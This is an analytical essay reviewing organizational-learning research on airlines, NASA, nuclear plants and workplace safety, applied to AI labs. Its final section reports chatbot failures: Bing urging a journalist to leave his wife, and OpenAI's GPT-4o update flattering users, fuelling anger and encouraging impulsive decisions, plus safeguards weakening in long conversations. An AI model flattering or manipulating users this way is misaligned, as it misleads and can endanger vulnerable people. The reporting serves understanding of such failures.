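The local-search prediction is that remedies stay close to the last failure. Airlines offer a way to test this because US investigators record what caused each accident. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) uses the investigators' reports to study 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An accident here means a death, a serious injury or substantial aircraft damage. An incident is a less serious event that affected safety or could have.

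For each airline and year, they calculated the number of events per 100,000 departures and tested whether it depended on events in the previous three years. They counted events from one year earlier in full, those from two years earlier at two-thirds and those from three years earlier at one-third. They also controlled for the airline's size, age and profitability, among other things.

Airlines with more recent events had lower rates afterwards, but only slightly. Each extra event went with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, when the average was about 4. The variety of causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, and measured variety with an entropy index:

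H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. H is 0 if every cause is of the same type and 1.39 if the causes fall equally into four types. When the causes of an airline's individual events were one standard deviation more varied, the airline later had 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The difference was 1.66 when variety was measured across all of an airline's events together.

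An airline executive gave an example of why variety in accidents might help airlines learn. In one accident, a pilot took off without having the plane de-iced. In another, a maintenance crew fixed a warning light but forgot to put the covers back on the engine drives, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline could have disciplined the pilot and retrained the crew, but having two such different accidents within a year led managers to look for a common cause. They found that the airline's culture prized on-time departures, which had put everyone in a hurry.

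Repeated errors of one type did not reduce later errors of that type, except among events with a single cause, so a narrow remedy seems to work only for the simplest failures. Airlines whose events had varied causes also had fewer pilot errors later. This is what one would expect if their managers had stopped blaming pilots and looked for other causes, but Haunschild and Sullivan note that the pilots themselves may have learned more from varied events. Variety made no difference for the largest carriers, whose rates fell as the whole industry gained experience.

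The evidence on the severity of past events doesn't fit the theory neatly. Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* summarises the research on airlines, mines and rockets as showing that worse failures prompt more learning. Yet in Haunschild and Sullivan's main results, airlines with more severe past events had higher event rates afterwards, by about 2.2 events per 100,000 departures for each step on a four-step severity scale. Perhaps this is mainly because airlines that were already dangerous had more severe accidents. Among airlines that flew only one or a few types of plane, more severe past events were followed by lower event rates.

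A study of US railroads comes closest to testing performance feedback theory, because it compares each firm's accident rate with an aspiration level. In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from its aspiration level, it benefited less from its own operating and accident experience and more from that of other railroads. Dahlin and Baum conclude that firms search locally when results are about as good as they expect, and more widely when results are not.

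This finding limits the local-search prediction. A railroad with a slightly bad year should look for a remedy in its own record, while one with a terrible year should pay more attention to other railroads' experience. The finding also covers railroads with unusually good records, which is surprising under the simplest version of the theory, where success makes firms stop searching.

*How airlines learn from airline accidents* (Kim and Rhee, 2017) studied US carriers from 1990 to 2014. The larger the share of accident causes that lay inside the company, the more its accident rate fell afterwards, especially for airlines performing below their aspiration level. Struggling railroads, by contrast, learned less from their own accidents, but the two studies make different comparisons. Kim and Rhee compare an airline's internal causes with external ones such as weather, while Dahlin and Baum compare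 a railroad's accidents with those of other railroads. A firm in trouble could well examine both its own mistakes and its rivals' accidents.

It could also do neither. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Air France, which flew the same aircraft, had not made the changes when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

### Learning and then forgetting

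*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) suggests why safety lessons fade. A serious error shifts a firm's attention towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. As the effect weakens, the firm returns to those aims, and the resulting activity leads to the next error. This resembles Cyert and March's description of firms as dealing with conflicting goals one at a time.

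Haunschild and colleagues developed the idea from the loss of two US Space Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, and tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. The drug firms behaved as the theory predicted, and they are the real test because the theory was built to fit NASA's history.

Liu and Triantis simulated this argument. In their model, attention to safety jumps after an error and then decays exponentially, falling to e^(−t/T) of its starting level after t years without another error. If T is three years, about half the attention remains after two years and a fifth after five. The simulation adds no data, but it shows a problem with learning from failure. Firms that take safety seriously have fewer errors, so they learn less from them.

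NASA invested heavily in safety after the Challenger accident. The Shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. All seven people on board died. NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster and fly again. A White House committee later put the cost of recovery at $12 billion, including a replacement Shuttle, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). Both the money and the delay count as safety investment under the definition used for AI labs. NASA also set up a safety office at its headquarters and moved management of the Shuttle there.

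In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA announced that it would cut the Shuttle budget by 3 to 5% a year for five years. The board traces this to a perception that the agency had overreacted to Challenger and that layers of inspection had made the safety programme bloated. The cuts then went much further:

| People working on the Shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
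| NASA headquarters staff | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| All NASA staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

Over roughly the same decade, the Shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency for most of this time, called the idea that budget cuts would affect Shuttle safety "a bunch of crap".

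These figures cover all Shuttle workers, so they don't show how many safety jobs disappeared. A 1994 outside review found the early savings came mainly from efficiencies. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes losses that clearly involved safety. A 1996 contract handed much of the Shuttle's operation to a private company, and NASA gave up tens of thousands of mandatory inspection points and much of its own safety expertise. The safety office created after Challenger had never received direct authority over safety work across the agency. Safety staff at the space centres still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

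Several warnings preceded the Columbia accident. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was removing the double checks that kept crews alive. In 1996 NASA moved Shuttle management from headquarters back to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, the head of the programme, objected that this restored the arrangement from before Challenger, and resigned. After several close calls, the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team told NASA to provide enough people and money to stop processes critical to flight safety from eroding. NASA stopped the job cuts in 2000. Columbia broke up on its return from orbit on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people, after foam insulation had damaged it during launch.

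The two accidents had different technical causes. NASA fixed the booster seal after Challenger, but Columbia was lost because of damage from foam. The Columbia board criticized accident investigations because they tend to identify the part that broke and the person nearest to it, after which people believe the problem is solved. The Challenger commission did recommend wider reforms, but some of the management reforms did not last, unlike the redesigned joint.

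Forgetting was one cause, and budget pressure was another. Managers would have had less to spend even if they had remembered Challenger perfectly. The end of the Cold War removed much of the political case for human space flight, and the White House and Congress held NASA's budget roughly flat. The government also required NASA to cover Space Station overruns from the human space flight budget, and the Shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget.

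It is also hard to say whether the reforms made the Shuttle safer. NASA lost one Shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88. Even if the risk had been the same throughout, there would have been about a 40% chance that at least one of the two losses fell within the first 25 flights. Warwick reported for the aviation site FlightGlobal that the board had no confidence that NASA could fly the Shuttle safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance".

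### Lucky escapes

Before the Columbia accident, a piece of insulating foam came loose and damaged one of the Shuttle Atlantis's boosters, according to the University of Colorado Denver. The mission went ahead normally, and NASA did little to follow up. Desai attributes this to people at NASA counting the flight as a success. After Columbia, NASA stopped shuttle flights and investigators recommended 29 changes.

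Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people judge near misses in experiments published in 2008. They asked participants, some of them from NASA, to judge a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Every participant read about the same decisions, including one to skip a check because time was short, but the ending varied. The mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a serious problem and was saved by lucky timing. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one and much more favourably than the one who failed. In a related experiment with a simulated Mars rover, people who knew of earlier lucky escapes were more willing to drive the rover through dangerous weather.

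The participants gave too much weight to the good outcome, even though the manager had done nothing to bring it about. They mistook the near miss for a success, so they saw nothing to fix.

Airlines sometimes do better than this. When Haunschild and Sullivan analysed incidents separately from accidents, airlines with more recent incidents had lower incident rates afterwards. The effect disappeared when Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for the variety of causes across incidents, which again suggests that what airlines learn depends on whether the events prompt them to investigate more deeply. A 2016 study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines improved after near misses with a clear threat of disaster, but not after those without one.

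Regulators also count airlines' incidents, an advantage that most industries lack. Reported incidents rose substantially after the US aviation regulator introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984. A firm that keeps its own count can leave out events it considers harmless, which are the ones people are worst at judging.

### When one firm's accident frightens a whole industry

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped.

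The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there closed off the leak in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos asking for clearer instructions to operators, but no such instructions had reached Three Mile Island when its valve stuck. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that before disasters, including Three Mile Island and Challenger, people typically knew about the hazards but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons.

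The accident had a much larger effect than the near miss. By the end of 1979, US electricity companies with nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants with teams that include experienced staff from other companies, and it circulates incident reports so that operators in Pennsylvania learn about a stuck valve in Ohio. It also rates each plant and discusses the result with the company's chief executive, and the industry's insurer has considered the ratings when setting premiums.

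Nuclear companies tightened safety after Three Mile Island, although performance feedback theory predicts that firms relax after a rival's accident. They expected the public and the government to judge them together, and another meltdown anywhere could have closed every plant in the country. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the industry's self-regulatory institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk. The federal regulator was also ordering expensive changes, and companies may have hoped to avoid further orders by policing themselves. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that an accident can lead to safety investment across an industry, but outside pressure explains that investment at least as well as the theory's account, in which firms search for solutions after falling short of their own goals.

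It also shows that lessons need a way to get from one firm to another. In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways a freight railroad can learn from accidents. It can analyse its own, copy how other railroads responded to theirs, adopt what outside investigators recommend after a particular accident, or comply with rules that regulators write after studying accidents across the industry. Outsiders do the analysis in the last two.

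### Luck and regulators

Accident rates may also fall after an accident even if firms learn nothing from it. Suppose an airline's risk never changes and it averages three incidents a year. In some years it will have six by chance. The expected number for the following year is still three, so the airline's record will probably improve even if it does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any study that selects firms just after a bad year.

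Haunschild and Sullivan consider whether luck explains one of their results, the drop in repeated errors after events with a single cause. They reply that luck would have produced the same drop after events with several causes, which they did not find. This is a good answer, but only for that result. The link between a higher number of recent events and a lower later rate is weak enough that luck could explain some of it. Their measure of variety across events has a similar weakness, because an airline with more events has more chances to show different causes (the correlation between variety and number of events is 0.82). Variety within single events is less correlated with the number of events (0.58) and still predicts lower rates, so luck probably does not explain the whole pattern.

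Luck explains the coal figures less well. If luck were the only cause, a mine's risk after an accident would be at its usual level, not 85% below it and then rising back over the next three years. The main doubt is what the usual level was, since a mine that has one fatal accident in 250 years has almost no record from which to estimate it.

Regulators are harder to rule out as the cause, but in coal mining, the mine that had the accident probably reacted before the rules changed. The effect there was strongest in the first two years, which is quick for new legislation. At other mines the effect grew stronger after three or four years, and BYU suggests that tighter regulation was the likely reason. Regulators may still have contributed to the early effect, because an inspector can arrive at a mine the day after a death and order changes on the spot.

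Regulators may have played a larger part in the airline results. Haunschild and Sullivan found that larger and more varied carriers improved as the industry's total experience grew, but this measure also reflects better technology and stricter supervision. They suggest that the US aviation regulator may have pressed these airlines harder than the smaller ones.

Regulators were often reacting to accidents, so accidents still came first even if regulators caused much of the improvement. But in that case, the firms' own search for solutions would matter less than performance feedback theory implies. An industry without inspectors or independent crash investigators could expect only the improvement that firms make on their own, which these studies did not measure separately.

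## Do profit, slack and competition change how much safety those firms buy?

Between accidents, firms decide how often to service their machines, how long to train people and when to replace old equipment. Outside AI, the slack prediction implies that firms do more servicing, training and replacement when they have money to spare, and the pressure prediction implies that they do less when competition is strong. Few firms record what they spend on safety, so researchers mostly compare a firm's finances with its accidents, injuries or breaches of safety rules.

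### Do richer airlines have fewer accidents?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modelled the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year as:

expected accidents = D × exp(b₀ + b₁M + …)

D is the number of departures in thousands. M is the airline's operating margin in the previous year, meaning its profit before interest and tax as a share of sales. The remaining terms control for the length of its flights, its experience, its foreign routes and anything that affected all airlines in a given year. Rose used the previous year's margin because accidents are expensive, and a crash that reduced the same year's profits would make low profits appear to have caused it.

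Rose estimated b₁ at −0.969, so a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. An airline with half a million flights a year would have one fewer accident every eight years.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.537. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, the effect was larger and more precise. An airline's lasting competence can't explain why its accidents rise after its less profitable years, so this is good evidence against the idea that competent managers simply both make money and prevent crashes.

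The effect seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. Among the largest, Rose found no clear link between profit and accidents. In her 1981 to 1986 data on less serious incidents, small airlines reported 4 to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of margin, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Airlines differ in how much they report, so the incident figures may not be fully reliable. To explain the difference, Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the safety regulator may watch them more closely.

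Rose also tested working capital, which is closer to slack, or spare cash, than a high margin is. More working capital was associated with fewer incidents at medium-sized airlines but more incidents at small and large ones. Her results are therefore stronger evidence that low profits reduce safety at small airlines than that spare cash improves safety.

*Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, by Golbe and Filer, describes a 1990 study of airlines by Talley and Bossert. Talley and Bossert found that profitability was related to maintenance spending, but that maintenance spending was not significantly related to accidents. Accidents are so rare that a real benefit from maintenance spending could easily go undetected.

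### The risk of being close to the target

Madsen, who also studied the coal mines, looked at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012), he based the study on the behavioural theory of the firm, so he compared each airline's profits with a target rather than with zero. The airlines had 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane.

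Accident risk was highest when profits were close to the target, and it fell as profits moved further above or below it. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports a 7% fall in risk for every 10% by which profits deviated from the target. If that effect compounds, an airline 30% above or below its target has about 20% less risk than one exactly on target. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

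In Madsen's data, an airline far below its profit target becomes more dangerous as its profits recover, until it reaches the target. This doesn't fit well with the simple claim that poor firms cut safety. If they did, risk would fall steadily as profits rose.

Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. A manager who is 2% short of a profit target might close the gap by postponing some training, but one who is 40% short can't, and so has less reason to try. March and Shapira's survival point offers another explanation. An airline with terrible results may become cautious because it could not survive a crash. It may also ground its oldest planes because it has fewer passengers, which would lower the risk without any new effort on safety.

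Madsen and Rose both imply that an airline earning a steady 1% margin is relatively risky, Rose because its profit is low and Madsen because it is on target. But if an airline's margin falls from 8% to 1%, Rose's estimates imply more accidents the following year and Madsen's imply fewer. Madsen thinks earlier studies gave conflicting answers because they fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. The two studies also cover different decades, and neither rules out the other.

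Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, studied how airlines decide whether to replace aircraft models they consider less safe after an accident that destroys a plane. Replacement is expensive because an airline may have to sell at a discount and buy at a premium. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, Gaba and Greve used fleet and accident records from airlines around the world. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with worse safety records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell than those with higher profits.

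That is the opposite of what the slack prediction implies. Gaba and Greve attribute it to concern for survival, because a profitable airline can survive a scandal that might put a weak one out of business. Low-profit airlines were also more inclined to sell planes when press coverage of those planes was worst. Top managers may suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere in the company has made flying less safe, and replace planes to compensate. A low-profit airline could therefore be less safe in general, as Rose found, and still react more strongly to an accident.

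However, selling planes also raises cash, which low-profit airlines need anyway, so some of the 55% may be an ordinary response to poor finances that happened to follow a crash. If another airline buys the plane and keeps flying it, the sale protects the seller more than it protects passengers as a whole.

### Debt, cash and injured workers

Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so they allow larger studies. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from US workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. They had 43,721 yearly records from 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009, and the average injury rate was about 4 per 100 workers a year.

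Cohn and Wardlaw give examples of safety spending. A firm can replace steel hoisting cables with more expensive synthetic ones that recoil less when they snap, or pay some people overtime so that others have time to sit on a safety committee. Patterson-UTI, an oil drilling company, estimated that it had spent $150 million on training and safety improvements over about a decade, equal to 7% of its income. Such spending is easy to cut when money is short because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to prove.

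When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. These figures compare each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between dangerous and safe workplaces do not explain them. But in the same comparison, injuries had no clear relationship with a company's cash balance or cash flow. This counts against the slack prediction, because cash is the purest form of slack.

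Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for companies that gained or lost money for reasons unrelated to safety. They found three such cases:

- In 2004, the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- During the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies whose debts were falling due struggled to borrow again.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses.

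Each time, injuries fell at companies that gained money, or rose at those that lost it, relative to similar workplaces elsewhere. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.7% in the tax case, 11.9% in the credit case and 8.4% in the oil case. (The 11.9% looks too high, since the coefficient they report works out at about 9%.)

These are extrapolations from much smaller changes. The tax break was associated with a fall of only about 2.4% in the average injury rate. The credit case is the weakest of the three, because injuries in the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the crisis. The oil case is based on only 19 producers. The tax case has neither problem, and its result is in the same direction. In the tax and oil cases, the response was stronger at companies with more debt, as one would expect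 if money mainly helps companies that are short of it.

Filer and Golbe (2003) reached a different conclusion about debt. In *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety*, they found that US firms with more debt had safer workplaces, but only when their operating margins were relatively low. Higher margins also went with safer workplaces, but only among firms with the lowest margins. An earlier version of the paper used 5,492 government safety inspections at 793 plants in 13 industries between 1972 and 1987. It measured safety by the number of serious violations inspectors found, which was zero in over 70% of inspections.

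The effect of debt in that earlier version depended on the statistical model. Indebted firms had more violations when Golbe and Filer ignored lasting differences between plants, but fewer when they accounted for those differences. They have good reason to prefer the second model, but the result is hard to rely on because its sign changes so easily.

Golbe and Filer may disagree with Cohn and Wardlaw because the two pairs measured different things. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. Golbe and Filer add that lenders prefer assets they can check. An indebted firm might therefore buy a guard for a machine, which an inspector can see, rather than slow down the production line, which might prevent more injuries. Its inspection record would then improve even as more workers were injured.

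Economists also disagree about how debt affects safety. The better evidence suggests that it increases injuries. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety deteriorated at companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say over how a company operates. The paper attributes this to pressure from creditors to cut costs. Some economists instead expect debt to make managers careful, because lenders watch them and bankruptcy is closer.

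### Just making the numbers

Firms can also cut safety when they are doing fairly well. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injuries at companies that met analysts' profit forecasts, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, with injuries at companies that missed them or beat them by more. The data covered 868 US firms from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly workplace records, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

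Injury rates were about 12% higher at the firms that met or just beat the forecast. About 1 in 24 of their workers had a reported injury, compared with 1 in 27 elsewhere. At these firms, injuries rose as discretionary spending per employee fell and as output per employee increased. Discretionary spending is only a stand-in for safety spending. The workload effect was small, and 10% more output per worker went with about 1% more injuries than at other firms.

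This supports Madsen's view that danger is greatest near a target. But firms that narrowly missed their forecasts presumably tried to save money too, and their injury rates were not as high. Perhaps the firms that made the cuts were the ones that met their forecasts. If so, the danger depends more on what managers do to reach a target than on how close the firm comes to it.

Caskey and Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the effect was weaker in highly unionised industries, because unions negotiate safety measures and check that employers follow them. It was also weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation insurance, and among firms that did a lot of government work, because governments may refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. Each of these conditions gave managers a stronger reason to prevent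 injuries, even when they were rushing to meet a forecast.

Analysts' forecasts may lead firms to cut corners on safety, but scrutiny from analysts can also discourage this. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found fewer injuries at firms followed by more analysts, especially where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on investor calls when more analysts were present.

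Leaving the stock market may also improve safety. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study in which safety improved over the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies. Such buyouts usually add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence suggests would lead to more injuries. The benefit of no longer having to meet quarterly forecasts could outweigh the effect of the debt. The new owners may also want a clean safety record to show buyers when they sell.

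### British manufacturers and their spare resources

In *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues tested performance feedback theory on deliberate or reckless conduct. They studied 187 cases, most of them about safety, in which British authorities had found a privately owned manufacturer in breach of safety or environmental law between 2008 and 2012. They paired each manufacturer with a firm of similar sales in the same industry that had no breach that year. Such findings follow criminal prosecution, and only about 2.5% of the firms in their data had one in a given year.

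The researchers compared each firm's return on assets with two targets, its own average over the previous two years and the average for its industry. The further a firm was above or below either target, the more likely it was to be in breach. Madsen had found the opposite pattern in airlines, where the danger was greatest near the target, and had expected other industries to repeat it.

Both patterns could be real. Airlines face constant inspection, and most airline accidents don't involve a crime. A manufacturer in serious trouble may see breaking the law as a quick way to save money, while a manager chasing the last 2% of a profit target may just hurry people. But the British result depends heavily on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, the correlations between breaches and the four measures of distance from target range only from −0.09 to 0.01. The pattern also disappeared for firms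 with several sites when they were below target. Madsen's curve therefore has more support, including from Caskey and Ozel, although it too comes from observational data.

Wiengarten and colleagues also tested whether slack protects workers. In theory, a factory that is behind on profit can use up spare stock or give idle workers more to do, and leave its safety budget alone. They looked at three kinds of spare resources, with these results:

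| Spare resource | Behind own past results | Behind the industry | Ahead of own past results | Ahead of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Fewer breaches | Fewer breaches | More breaches | No clear effect |
| Labour | No clear effect | Fewer breaches | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Production capacity | More breaches | More breaches | Fewer breaches | No clear effect |

Slack was associated with fewer breaches in four of the twelve tests and with more in three. It helped most at struggling firms, but even there, spare production capacity was associated with more breaches. Wiengarten and colleagues could not readily explain this. Perhaps a factory with idle machines has weak demand and cannot easily turn the machines into cash.

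Among successful firms, slack made little difference. Wiengarten and colleagues think overconfidence is the most likely reason, because managers who had run out of legal ways to improve should have behaved better when they had spare resources. They mention BP, which was highly profitable for a decade before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill but had a poor safety culture. Their data can't show what managers were thinking, but the result is a reason not to assume that rich firms are careful.

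### Competition with a regulator watching

In 1978, the US government began to let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Until then, airlines had competed on service because regulation limited competition on price. Rose describes the worry that the industry's good safety record had depended on protection from price competition.

In her data, which run to 1986, accident risk did not rise after deregulation. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar view, although by 1988 people were flying 41% more on the major airlines than the earlier trend would have suggested. An important reason, it says, is that the government never deregulated safety. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to write and enforce the rules.

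Raghavan and Rhoades later used a longer run of data, however, and found in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (2005) that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. US accident counts include minor collisions on the ground, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more deaths. Still, the case that competition did no harm is strongest for the first few years after 1978.

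Competition gave airlines little reason to become safer, either. Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, notes that airlines rarely compete on safety and that mainstream carriers differ little in how safe they are. Passengers know much less than airlines do about how well they maintain their planes, so passengers can hardly reward the careful ones. Regulators set a minimum standard that price competition could not push airlines below.

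Nuclear power provides a cleaner test. From the late 1990s, electricity companies sold about half of US nuclear reactors to independent firms. The old owners had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not.

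Safety did not get worse, and may have improved. In a London School of Economics blog summary, Hausman (2014) reports that the reactors companies had sold had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and that workers there were exposed to less radiation. Output rose by 10 percentage points at the same time, so the new owners did not make the plants safer by running them less.

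Hausman's explanation is that safety problems cost the new owners more. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so they lose a large profit each day it is shut down. The regulator can close an unsafe plant, so a new owner who neglects maintenance risks losing months of income. The old owners could recover many of their costs through regulated prices.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) rechecked the result for emergency reactor shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, Lei and Tsai found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. *Comment* (Hausman, 2019) responded to their criticisms. The claim that competition improved nuclear safety is therefore in doubt, but Lei and Tsai did not find that competition made reactors more dangerous.

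Neither side could measure the most important risk, the chance of a meltdown. Small failures probably rise and fall with that risk, but there have been too few meltdowns to check. Hausman adds that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because they would not pay its full cost. She also expects this incentive to weaken when a plant is about to close, because its owner has little future profit to protect.

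The speed of change may also matter. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* drew lessons from US aviation, US railroads and British nuclear power. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, the researchers found no widespread safety lapses, and the long-term safety records of airlines and railroads improved. They warned that staff cuts, new management and financial pressure could still cause trouble during the transition to deregulation.

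These industries competed mainly on price. A nuclear company can sell all the power it makes at the market rate, so it gains nothing by starting a reactor a month before its rival. Competition among AI labs to release a model first could put more pressure on safety.

### When spare money buys safety

Extra money helps most when a firm has been going without precautions it already wanted. This fits the findings for small airlines, the indebted companies in the tax case and the plants with the lowest margins. The claim is narrower than the slack prediction, which says that spare resources also encourage firms to try safety measures they would otherwise never have considered. None of these studies clearly shows firms doing that, and the lack of any effect at large airlines is evidence against it.

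A firm with money may still not spend it on safety if its managers need that money to reach a profit target, or if past success has convinced them that the firm is safe. The firms that best avoided these problems had someone outside management who could penalize the firm for harm, such as a union, an insurer, a government customer or a regulator with the power to close a plant. Spare resources also have to be the kind that safety work needs. A frontier lab with billions of dollars resembles a large airline more than a small one, so another billion might change little. Its safety researchers might gain more from extra computing time or a few more weeks before a release.

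## Did chatbot failures lead labs to invest in safety?

AI companies' first widely publicised failures came from chatbots. In February 2023, days after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, the bot told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions because the bot misbehaved mostly in long ones. Microsoft began relaxing the limit within days, and by June it allowed 30. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people and began restoring the feature about six months later.

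Both companies acted within days, as the failure prediction implies. Microsoft gave up very little, but Google went half a year without a feature its rivals offered. There is more public evidence about the failures of 2025 and early 2026, including evidence of what staff knew beforehand.

### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see the problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

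The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

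Some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI released the update because the model did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. This fits Greve's point that managers with numeric goals attend only to what the numbers measure. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), so there was no sycophancy score that could fall short of a goal. However, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written principles for its models had an entire section against sycophancy.

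Restoring the old model dealt only with the symptom. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when users like the model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, says the company was also changing how it used feedback to give long-term satisfaction more weight. These changes concern the process behind the failure, including the decision to trust users' ratings over the testers' doubts. Judged by what OpenAI announced, the case counts against the local-search prediction.

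The rollback took about a day and undid the update's other improvements, such as fresher data. Keeping the promise to block launches could require a much larger sacrifice, because OpenAI would have to delay a model that users like. Over the following year, OpenAI's main posts about distressed users described many new tests but no blocked launch. In May 2025 the company said that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process, and it added this to its standard safety tests only in October, after a lawsuit.

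### After the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that he had relied on ChatGPT as a coach. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so the update played no part in his death. OpenAI fixed the failure it knew about by returning users to the previous version, which Raine had probably been using in his last weeks and whose dangers the company had not yet fully examined.

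OpenAI responded on the day of the lawsuit with *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025), parental controls reached all users on 29 September, which was 34 days after the lawsuit. Parents can use the controls to restrict how a teenager uses ChatGPT and can receive alerts about signs of acute distress.

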